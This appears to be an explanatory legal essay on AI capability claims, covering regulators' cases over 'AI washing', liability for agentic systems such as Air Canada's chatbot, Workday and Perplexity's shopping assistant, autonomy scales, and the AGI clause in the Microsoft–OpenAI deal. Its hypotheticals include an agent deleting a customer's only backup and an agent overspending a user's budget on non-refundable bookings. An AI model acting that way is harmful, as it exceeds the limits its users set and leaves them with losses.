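The FTC treats a factual claim in an advertisement as an implied promise that the seller has good reason to believe it. Under a policy the agency adopted in 1984, a company must have this "reasonable basis" before it runs the advertisement. A seller who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. If the advertisement cites no particular evidence, the amount required depends on factors including the product, the cost of research, the harm a false claim would do and what experts in the field would consider adequate.

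A company can break the law with a true marketing claim if it had no evidence for the claim when it made it. The FTC must first show that a label makes a factual claim, because puffery needs no evidence. It can then prove its case by showing that the company never tested the product, which is often easier than proving that the product doesn't work.

### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer", a phrase that could describe anything from a program that fills in parking appeals to a substitute for a law firm. In the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the agency interpreted the phrase alongside the rest of the company's advertising, which warned customers against "iffy" templates and promised them an "ironclad" demand letter tailored to their case. The FTC concluded that DoNotPay was claiming its technology operated like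 a human lawyer, meaning that it could apply the relevant law to each customer's situation, avoid problems such as a missed filing deadline, and detect legal violations on a customer's business website.

DoNotPay had almost no evidence for this. According to the FTC, it never tested whether the legal features worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and it had not hired any lawyers to do so. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault supplied a short phrase about the incident and received a half-page letter. The website also attributed praise for the robot lawyer to the *Los Angeles Times*, but it came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper runs for young people.

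The FTC charged that DoNotPay's comparison of its product with a lawyer was false, misleading or "not substantiated at the time", so it did not have to specify whether the product performed badly or was untested. It alleged that other claims were simply false, including that DoNotPay could check a business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's January 2025 order required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may still claim to perform like a lawyer, but only if it has "competent and reliable evidence", which the order defines as objective tests or studies by qualified people, using methods the profession accepts as accurate. The same condition applies to claims that it matches an accountant, a doctor or a translator.

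This approach still works as the technology changes. AI models have improved a great deal since DoNotPay made its claims, and a service built on a current one might pass such a test. But the company would have to test its own service, because a model's good exam results don't show that the letters DoNotPay produces with it are sound. The order doesn't specify how good a lawyer the service has to match, so it has some of the same ambiguity as definitions of AGI that refer to "human" ability.

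An earlier attempt to restrict only the wording of DoNotPay's marketing had failed. In January 2022, its chief executive promised the State Bar of California that the company would stop calling the service "the world's first robot lawyer", but the FTC found the phrase still in use in November 2023.

### Air AI and the replacement of staff

Air AI sold "conversational AI" for telephone calls, which it claimed could do the job of a full-time human agent. The FTC's charges against the company have much less to do with agentic AI or the replacement of employees than the law firm DLA Piper (2025) suggests.

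The FTC (2025) brought its main deception counts against Air AI over promised earnings and refunds. Customers paid up to $30,000 for an "Access Card" and up to $100,000 for a licence to resell the software. One contract guaranteed that the buyer would earn at least double the card's initial cost within six months or could get a refund. The FTC alleged that most customers made nothing and that the company very rarely paid refunds. In August 2024 one owner told customers that the owners were "completely out of cash", but Air AI kept selling licences.

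The FTC also alleged that Air AI did not give buyers the earnings statements required by a federal rule on business opportunities. Under that rule, sellers must have written support for any earnings claim when they make it, and must give buyers a statement showing how many earlier customers earned that much. Only a count under the telemarketing rule mentions the quality of the software, and it lists quality as one of several alternatives, alongside refunds and profitability, so the FTC could have won on every count without proving what the AI could do on the phone.

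In March 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with an $18 million judgment, most of it suspended because the defendants could not pay. They would pay $50,000, half the price of the most expensive licence. The settlement would ban them from selling business opportunities, but they could still sell AI agents if they described the agents truthfully.

The case is therefore weak evidence of how the law treats the word "agentic". It suggests that the FTC will keep pursuing ordinary deception by AI companies, although the White House has told the agency to review past orders that unduly burden innovation. Mondaq's *FTC Files New AI Washing Case* predicts that such cases will continue because they don't depend on new legal theories.

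Regulators can check a claim much more easily when it includes a percentage. Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than chance if half the samples were human. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims without evidence.

### What companies told investors

In March 2024, the SEC settled with two firms over their claims about AI. Delphia, an investment adviser, said its AI used client data to predict which companies would succeed. The SEC found that Delphia did not have the AI capabilities it described, and the company paid a $225,000 penalty. Global Predictions, which paid $175,000, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts that, according to the SEC, its platform did not provide. Neither firm admitted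 or denied the findings.

Investment advisers are subject to a rule much like the FTC's. They must reasonably believe they can support a factual claim in an advertisement if the SEC asks. The SEC could therefore challenge the word "first" by asking Global Predictions for its evidence, without surveying every other adviser.

Kubient, an advertising technology company, had an AI product and reported $1.3 million in revenue for testing it on two customers' data, according to Goodwin's newsletter *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025), which covers several cases. The SEC alleged that the tests never took place and that the company's president had fabricated the reports. Those figures and Kubient's claims about the AI's success helped it raise $33 million from investors.

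Presto Automation and Nate misstated how much their software did without human help. Presto said its voice system for drive-through restaurants eliminated the need for human order-taking. In January 2025 the SEC found that the vast majority of orders placed through Presto's own technology had needed human intervention. Presto had also failed to disclose that the first systems it deployed ran on another company's technology. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

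The company Nate offered an app that completed online purchases for its users. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. He had told them that the app bought things without human intervention except in unusual cases. Prosecutors alleged that the true rate of automation was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

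A Nate user who ordered shoes might have received them whether software or a person placed the order. The difference mattered to investors because software can handle another million purchases cheaply, while a company that relies on people has to hire more of them. A claim of automation can therefore matter far more to an investor than to a customer.

Claims like Presto's and Nate's are easy to test in principle, by counting the orders that a person helped with. But the company must specify whose help counts. If a worker overseas corrects an order while the restaurant's own employees do nothing, a rate that counts only those employees would make the system look independent.

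### Why Tesla's investors lost

Private investors have a harder task than the SEC. To sue for fraud, they must identify a false or misleading statement and give specific facts strongly suggesting *scienter*, meaning that the speaker intended to deceive or was deliberately reckless. They usually have to do this before they can demand the company's internal documents. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) counts seven AI-related securities suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025.

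Tesla shareholders sued over statements the company and Elon Musk made between 2019 and 2023 about its driving technology. A federal district court in California dismissed the case in September 2024, partly on two grounds that protect many technology companies.

The first was puffery. As Goodwin explains, the court held that "absurdly safe" and "superhuman" were too vague for investors to rely on. It did not treat Musk's claim that the cars' safety "bears out in the statistics" as puffery, because someone could check the statistics. "Superhuman" is debatable, since the investors argued that it meant safer than a human driver, which can also be measured. Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense* quotes the court's answer that such statements are "not objectively verifiable".

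The second ground was the statutory safe harbour for forward-looking statements. A company is not liable to investors for a prediction if it came with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't show that the speaker knew it was false. This covered Musk's forecasts of when Tesla's cars would drive themselves. The safe harbour is meant to let companies discuss their plans without being sued whenever they miss a deadline, but it also protects a chief executive whose forecasts are wrong year after year, as long as he believed each one when he made it.

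On 2 December 2025, three Ninth Circuit judges affirmed the dismissal of *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*. They held that the investors had not adequately alleged either falsity or scienter, and did not rely on puffery or the safe harbour.

The judges read Musk's statements about safety as meaning that a driver with Tesla's technology was safer than a driver without it, not that the car drove more safely than a human. Tesla had told people that the technology needed "a fully attentive driver". Musk had also described the software as "capable of zero intervention drives", but the judges did not take this to mean that the car was already fully autonomous, because he had mentioned that he still had to intervene. A casual listener could easily miss the difference between being capable of one drive without help and never needing help.

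At least four of the eight statements about timing were opinions, and the investors had not shown that Musk disbelieved them. Tesla's letters telling California's DMV that its city-driving feature was only Level 2 did not help the investors' case, because they came too late to prove earlier statements false and concerned a single feature. Tesla's warnings that the technology was complex and still evolving also made fraudulent intent less likely. The investors pointed to Musk's share sales, but needing cash to buy Twitter was a plausible innocent reason to sell.

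The decision is unpublished and sets no precedent. Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reports that the judges declined to rehear the case. They had found only that the complaint gave too little reason to think Tesla's statements were fraudulent, not that the statements were accurate.

Tesla's warnings helped it far more here than in the DMV's case, where they did not prevent a finding against its product names. This is partly because courts expect investors to weigh a slogan against a company's other disclosures, while car buyers may take a name at face value. The same appeals court made the point about investors in a binding decision in August 2025, *Sneed v. Talphera*, about a drug company's slogan. *Ninth Circuit Deems Company's Snappy Slogan Inadequate Support for Securities Fraud* (2025), by Cooley, the law firm that represented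 the company, adds that a warning letter from the drug regulator did not necessarily help to prove falsity. A regulator's finding that a label misleads customers may therefore do little to help shareholders' claims.

### When precision is a legal risk

These doctrines can penalise a company for being specific. Investors in General Motors sued over statements about Cruise, its robotaxi business. According to Pao and colleagues, lawyers at Cooley, a Michigan federal court in March 2025 dismissed the claims over phrases such as "fully driverless". Although "Level 4 autonomy" conveyed much the same thing to investors, the court did not reject the challenge to that phrase on falsity grounds, because it could not tell at that early stage whether the cars met SAE International's criteria.

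In August 2025 another court dismissed an investor suit against the software company GitLab, partly because its executives had prefaced their statements about AI with words like "we believe". The investors' witnesses, who were former employees, also did not name any feature that had underperformed.

Pao and colleagues expect companies to respond with vaguer descriptions, which would tell investors less. But a precise claim is a serious danger to a company only if it's wrong. Cruise's owner had the chance to defend "Level 4" with engineering evidence, and a company that has tested its product should be well placed to do the same.

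### "Agent washing"

Many companies selling AI agents already describe them vaguely. Gartner, a firm that advises businesses on technology, calls it "agent washing" when companies rebrand chatbots, assistants and older automation as agents. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reports Gartner's estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI are "real".

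The figure of 130 companies is Gartner's own judgement. Its public announcement in June 2025 did not list the companies or explain what a product had to do to qualify. The announcement included a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but Gartner asked them how much their organisations were investing, not whether the products were genuine. Since "agentic" may describe a spectrum, a slightly stricter or looser test could change the count a great deal. Gartner also sells advice on choosing between suppliers, so it benefits if buyers think the market is hard to judge.

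In a separate survey, Gartner (2025) found that 45% of marketing-technology leaders who were using or piloting AI agents thought suppliers' agents fell short of the promised performance. The survey doesn't show how many of these customers had been deceived, because a genuine agent can still do its job badly.

Gartner (2026) defines "autonomous planning", a term used in supply-chain software, by three things that a buyer can check. The system must generate plans automatically, choose the best one and carry it out without human intervention. A product that only recommends a plan does not meet this definition, however advanced its recommendations are. Gartner said in May 2026 that most products had not reached that standard.

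### Which claims can be tested

The table compares the main types of claim by what a regulator, customer or investor would have to check.

| Claim | What to check | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product uses AI in a particular way | Whether the system exists and has run as described | Delphia, Kubient | "AI" alone covers a great deal of ordinary software |
| It works without humans | The share of tasks that nobody touched | Presto, Nate | Deciding whose help counts |
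| It has a stated success rate | Results on a representative set of tasks | Workado | A seller can choose easy tasks |
| It matches a professional | Its work against that of qualified people | DoNotPay | Choosing the tasks and the standard |
| It will gain an ability by a certain date | What the speaker knew and believed | Tesla | Warnings and sincere optimism protect the speaker |
| It is "agentic" | Whatever factual claims accompany the word | Air AI | The word alone may promise very little |

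A seller can defend calling almost any product "agentic" if it chooses a step and uses a software tool. A customer can test a more specific claim, such as that the agent reorders stock without anyone's approval, by checking the records for approvals.

The FTC could still challenge the word alone if it showed that buyers take it to mean something the product lacks, as California did with "Autopilot". That would be harder with such a new word, especially when the buyers are businesses that can ask for a demonstration before they pay.

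## Who answers for an "agentic" or "autonomous" system

An AI agent can do harm even if its seller described it accurately. It might pay too much for a flight, reject a qualified job applicant or shop on a website whose owner has forbidden it. Somebody then has to answer for the result, and the labels can make it less clear who. "Agent" suggests that the software is a party in its own right, and "autonomous" suggests that nobody else was in control. Courts have mostly rejected both conclusions. They have had more trouble deciding which of the people and companies behind the software is responsible.

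### Two meanings of "agent"

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. If a purchasing manager signs an order within her authority, her employer has to pay for the goods. In computing, "agent" only describes what software does, and calling software an agent doesn't give it authority, duties or money.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, says that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. It calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways nobody expected.

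If a court treated an AI agent like a human one, a company could try to disown a promise its chatbot made, because a human agent who exceeds her authority does not always bind her principal. Businesses are also generally not liable for the carelessness of independent contractors, and a worker is more likely to count as a contractor if the business exercises little control over how the work is done. A company could then argue that it owed less because its software was more autonomous. An injured person could sue a human contractor instead, but could not collect damages from software, which has no assets.

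If a court mistakenly compared an AI agent to an employee, that could also help victims, because the company using it might be liable in more cases than it would be for a tool. An employer is liable for what its employees do wrong at work even if it chose and supervised them carefully. With a tool, the injured person usually has to show that somebody was careless or that the product was defective.

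American law on electronic contracts avoids confusion over the phrase "electronic agent" by defining it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, an electronic agent is a program or other automated means that acts "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can make a binding contract even if their users are unaware of it at the time. Under the official commentary, the program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. A federal statute from 2000 also accepts contracts made this way, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

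The drafters of the 1999 act foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they expected courts to adapt the definition if such programs appeared. They did not say whether the user should then be less responsible.

### A chatbot and a hiring tool

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. But the airline's policy required passengers to request the discount before flying, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In February 2024 the tribunal awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including fees.

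The tribunal treated the case as ordinary negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave him inaccurate information through the chatbot, and that he lost money by relying on it. The correct policy was on a page the chatbot linked to, but Sookman (2024) reports in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that the tribunal thought it reasonable for him to trust the chatbot.

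Air Canada is now famous for calling its chatbot "a separate legal entity", but those words were the tribunal's summary of the airline's argument. A BBC article quoted in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, attributes them to the airline. According to Lenczner Slaght (2024), a law firm, an employee represented Air Canada and argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. That would have been a bad argument about a human employee too. Apparently no one gave evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had built it. The case is therefore a weak test of whether sophisticated software could be liable for what it does, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

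*Mobley v. Workday* concerns "agent" in its legal sense. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday, the vendor, for discrimination. Federal employment law mainly binds employers, but it defines "employer" to include an employer's agents.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. Mobley alleged that the employers had handed over a traditional part of hiring, because the software recommended some applicants and rejected others. He said one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by its own criteria, which would not make the spreadsheet's maker an agent.

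Lin never suggested that the software was an agent, so headlines about an "AI agent" in this case are misleading. The alleged agent was Workday, a company that can owe duties and pay damages. The software's role still mattered, because the more judgement it exercised, the easier it was to say that employers had delegated a decision to Workday. In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

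### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can find and buy products for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization.

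Perplexity's public reply drew on the human sense of the word "agent". Customer Experience Dive quotes the company as objecting that Amazon did not believe in a customer's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". This comparison was risky for a defendant, because an employee who enters a shop that has banned him is trespassing, whatever his employer told him.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts. She said Perplexity entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). At the June hearing, according to a news report carried by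 Stockopedia, one appeals judge suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key that it then used to enter Amazon's computers, and another asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August the appeals court ruled for Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that it was the first federal appeals court to consider how the statute applies to agentic AI tools. The court wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The word "whoever" in the statute means a person, so the assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon.

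That did not settle the case, because Perplexity is a legal person and could have been the one using the tool. The court chose the user because of how the product works, which Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

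This distinguished Perplexity from Power Ventures, which the same court had held liable in 2016 for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could criminalise people for merely using an AI browser, and courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The judges reached the same result under California's equivalent law.

The route of the data is a reasonable basis for deciding who "accessed" a computer, but a much weaker one for deciding who should pay if the assistant buys the wrong thing. Perplexity's servers choose each step, wherever the request to Amazon comes from. An agent running in a browser on its developer's own servers could do the same shopping for the same customer, but Ropes & Gray think the outcome might be different. The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it expressly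 left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does to help its users. He says the provider becomes the legally relevant actor at some point, but calls that point "undefined and currently invisible". He also asks how Perplexity's success affects its users. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate users' access through its terms of service, so the finding that cleared Perplexity of hacking could expose its users to breach-of-contract claims.

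The Ninth Circuit left its August ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon says Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. If the dispute is about whether those servers contacted Amazon directly, it concerns the fact the ruling rests on.

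Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. In a notice, Amazon tells shoppers that an "unauthorized AI agent" violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin observes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill doesn't define "autonomously", but its definition of AI includes systems with varying levels of autonomy. A company therefore gets no advantage under this law by calling its product an autonomous agent instead of an assistant.

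An earlier version contained only the ban. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read it to exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The legislature then added a clause preserving other defences. A defendant can still argue, for example, that:

- the AI did not cause the harm, or something else would have caused it anyway;
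- nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm;
- another person or company was wholly or partly at fault, such as a user who ignored a warning or a business that altered the model;
- some other defence applies, such as an expired deadline for suing or a valid waiver.

The person suing must still prove every part of the claim. A defendant sued for negligence can try to show that it took reasonable care.

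A company can't defend itself by saying that its agent decided to act by itself, but it can argue that the harm was unforeseeable, which may differ only slightly. Suppose a company tells an agent to free up storage space, and the agent deletes a customer's only backup. The company can argue that no competent developer would have expected the deletion. To support that argument, it has to show what people did and knew, including what its engineers tested and what they knew of similar failures. It will also have some difficulty claiming surprise if it sold the agent as able to work out for itself how to reach a goal. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if the exact sequence of events was unusual.

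The new law probably changes few outcomes. The law firm Baker Botts says it eliminates a defence some developers have tried, but the Senate committee knew of no case in which the defence had succeeded, and the one attempt it cited was in Moffatt's case. In a letter asking the governor to sign the bill, the University of San Diego (2025) said the bill only clarified what its opponents already accepted. The law may still spare injured people from having to answer the defence. It doesn't help them choose between the developer and the user, since it binds both and lets each blame the other.

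### Software that learns under EU law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court must consider how the product might change if it can keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The directive can therefore treat an AI system's independence as part of a defective design, whereas AB 316 forbids a defendant to blame that independence for the harm.

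Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. This defence would be very useful to the maker of a system that learned dangerous behaviour later, but the directive removes it if the defect comes from software, updates or connected services that the manufacturer still controls, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply a necessary safety update. The manufacturer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control, although member states may limit this defence.

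Capability labels can also count, because the court considers how the manufacturer presented the product. If the manufacturer calls a system autonomous, customers are arguably entitled to expect it to be safe without constant supervision. The directive also makes technical cases easier to prove. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

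Under the directive, people can claim compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they did not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not have applied to Moffatt's airfare, Mobley's rejections or Amazon's complaint. It could help a family whose AI agent erased their photographs, but it does little about a shopping agent's most likely mistake, wasting its user's money. The European Commission also proposed rules to make fault easier to prove in other AI cases, but abandoned them in 2025.

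### Grading an agent's autonomy

If liability is to depend on how autonomous an agent is, someone has to measure its autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents", like the SAE scheme for cars, defines its levels by how roles are divided. At Level 1 the user is an *operator*, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At Level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At Level 3 the user is a *consultant*, who lets the agent lead but answers its questions about preferences. At Level 4 the user is an *approver*, who hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or is about to do something risky. At Level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can watch and press an emergency stop. The paper treats autonomy as a design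 choice separate from capability, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask permission for everything. It also suggests that an outside body could certify an agent's level.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, applied these levels to real products. It placed chat assistants mostly at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 and 5. Business platforms could be at Level 1 or 2 while a customer was designing an automated process, then at Levels 3 to 5 once the process was running. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had published safety evaluations specific to their work as agents. The researchers relied largely on public documents, so the other developers may have done unpublished tests.

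In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every action to watching for trouble, which may be better supervision. The data come from one company and end in January 2026, so the percentages may have changed. Still, they show that one product can operate at different levels of autonomy depending on its user, so a single level assigned to the product would often be wrong.

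### A trip that goes over budget

Suppose a woman in California asks an AI agent to book a trip for less than $1,200. She has saved her card details and turned off purchase approvals. The agent finds that the cheapest hotel is full and pays $1,900 for flights and a room, neither of which is refundable.

On Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, this travel agent is at Level 5 because its user only observes. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, instead grades agents by how much of the program the AI model controls. On that scale, the travel agent is a "multi-step agent", the second-highest of five levels, because the model decides what to do next and when to stop. The highest level is for systems that also write and run new code. The table changes one fact at a time.

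| Version of the story | User's role | Control by the model | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Observer (Level 5) | Multi-step agent | She owes the airline and hotel; her claim against the developer is uncertain |
| The agent wrote its own code to search for fares | Observer (Level 5) | Fully autonomous agent | The same |
| She saw the $1,900 total and approved it | Approver (Level 4) | Multi-step agent | She owes the sellers and has little claim against the developer |
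| The developer had promised that the agent could not exceed her budget | Observer (Level 5) | Multi-step agent | She owes the sellers but has a good claim against the developer |

Writing code raises the agent's rank on one scale but doesn't change who pays. The developer's promise could change who finally bears the loss, but it wouldn't affect the agent's rank on either scale. Her approval changes both the agent's level and the likely result, but it matters legally because she knew the price and accepted it. If the screen had hidden $700 in fees, the agent would still have been at Level 4, but she would have had a much stronger complaint.

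She owes the sellers in every version because they had no way of knowing her budget, and electronic-contracts law treats the AI agent as her tool. If a human travel agent had exceeded the same limit, she might have escaped the contract unless she had given the sellers reason to think he had authority, and they could have made a claim against him. Her card company probably won't cover the charges either. American law protects cardholders against charges made by another "person" without authority, and a tool isn't a person under that law or under the hacking statute.

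Her claim against the developer would depend mainly on its contract with her and its advertising. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the developer's terms may cap its liability. AB 316 would stop the developer from arguing that the agent overspent autonomously, but she would still need a legal basis for her claim.

### Should developers answer for more autonomous agents?

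The argument for shifting liability to developers starts with their greater control over the agent. A customer who sees only the receipt, instead of approving each purchase, cannot catch a mistake beforehand. The developer can test the agent on thousands of bookings, set a spending limit in ordinary code that the model cannot override, and correct an error for every customer at once. It can also insure against losses and include the cost in its price. If the developer profits from telling customers that they need not supervise the agent, it seems fair for it to pay for losses that result when they follow that advice.

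Once the relevant provisions of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act are in force, the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and a company will answer to the government for its driving. This applies only to cars that officials have found can drive safely without a human watching the road. No comparable authority examines software agents, so a similar rule for them would depend on the developer's own description of the agent.

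If developers faced more liability at Level 5 than at Level 4, they could avoid it by adding an approval button, knowing that most users would click it without reading. Responsibility would shift back to the user, but the agent would be no safer. Driver assistance already has this problem, since a Level 2 car can do nearly all the driving while the law treats the human as the driver.

Autonomy is also a poor measure of danger. An agent that sorts holiday photographs unsupervised could score higher for autonomy than one that moves money with its user's approval. Anthropic's figures also suggest that users often choose the level of autonomy themselves. A developer who supplied a working spending limit can fairly object to paying for losses after a customer turned it off. Another company, such as a travel firm, may have built the service on the developer's model, and it may know far more than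 the developer about refunds and hidden fees.

These objections count against a fixed rule that shifts liability from the user to the developer at a given level of autonomy. They are less persuasive against asking, in each case, who could have prevented the loss and whether the user had a real chance to do so. Under that approach, greater autonomy will often favor holding the developer liable, especially if its product gave the user no practical way to set a limit or stop a purchase. Holding the developer liable need not release anyone else. In *Mobley*, treating Workday as an agent would add a defendant, and the employers that used its software could still be liable for their own hiring.

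## AGI as a trigger in contracts

Two companies negotiating a contract can define a term such as "AGI" for themselves, while a customer or an accident victim has to deal with whatever label the seller chose. The companies' definition applies between them even if an ordinary buyer would understand the word differently. Microsoft and OpenAI had good reason to define "AGI" carefully, because under their 2019 deal Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. Over nearly seven years they changed both the test and who would apply it, and in April 2026 they largely stopped using AGI as a trigger.

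### A mission statement becomes a contract term

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, before it had a for-profit arm, and used the Charter's definition of AGI to explain the organisation's purpose. Its 2019 contract with Microsoft used almost the same words. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that the 36-page agreement, which became public as a trial exhibit in May 2026, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

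The Charter refers to "systems" and the contract to "a system", and the difference could matter. If a dozen specialised programs together outperformed humans at most work, they would arguably meet the Charter's definition but not the contract's.

Neither version defines "highly autonomous". An AI model might be able to run a project alone for a month while its developer requires a person to approve each payment. The model is highly autonomous if the term refers to ability. If it refers to working without approval, the developer can decide whether the model counts as AGI by keeping or removing the approval requirement.

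"Most economically valuable work" is no easier to apply, because the contract would have to specify how to count work. In an economy of 60 care workers paid $30,000 each and 40 lawyers paid $100,000 each, an AI system that outperformed only the lawyers would meet the "most" threshold if work were counted by wages (69%) but not if it were counted by workers (40%). The answer may also change over time. If AI makes translation almost free, translation loses most of its economic value, and the work that humans still do better becomes a larger share of the total.

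A mission statement can tolerate this vagueness because nobody loses money on the day it comes true. Microsoft could have lost a great deal.

### What Microsoft stood to lose

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Elon Musk's *Complaint* (2024) against OpenAI quotes a later statement on OpenAI's website that AGI "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" and that OpenAI's board "determines when we've attained AGI". The exclusion suited a nonprofit that had promised to develop AGI for everyone's benefit but needed an investor's money to do it.

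Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 (Quartz, 2026). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that access to the technology was central to its willingness to invest (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI (Prior, 2026). A declaration of AGI would not have ended all of that revenue, since OpenAI would still have needed to rent computers.

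In theory, OpenAI would benefit from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would benefit from a delay. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would use one impressive model as an excuse to declare AGI prematurely (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). In his complaint, Musk instead argued that the board installed after Sam Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 was beholden to Microsoft and would have "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI.

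Both fears were reasonable. In late 2023 OpenAI depended on Microsoft's cloud computing and, according to the complaint, had received only a fraction of the promised $10 billion. By 2025 it wanted other investors and other cloud providers, so it had more to gain from ending Microsoft's privileges.

### The $100 billion test

OpenAI and Microsoft never published their next test for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors. According to the report, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

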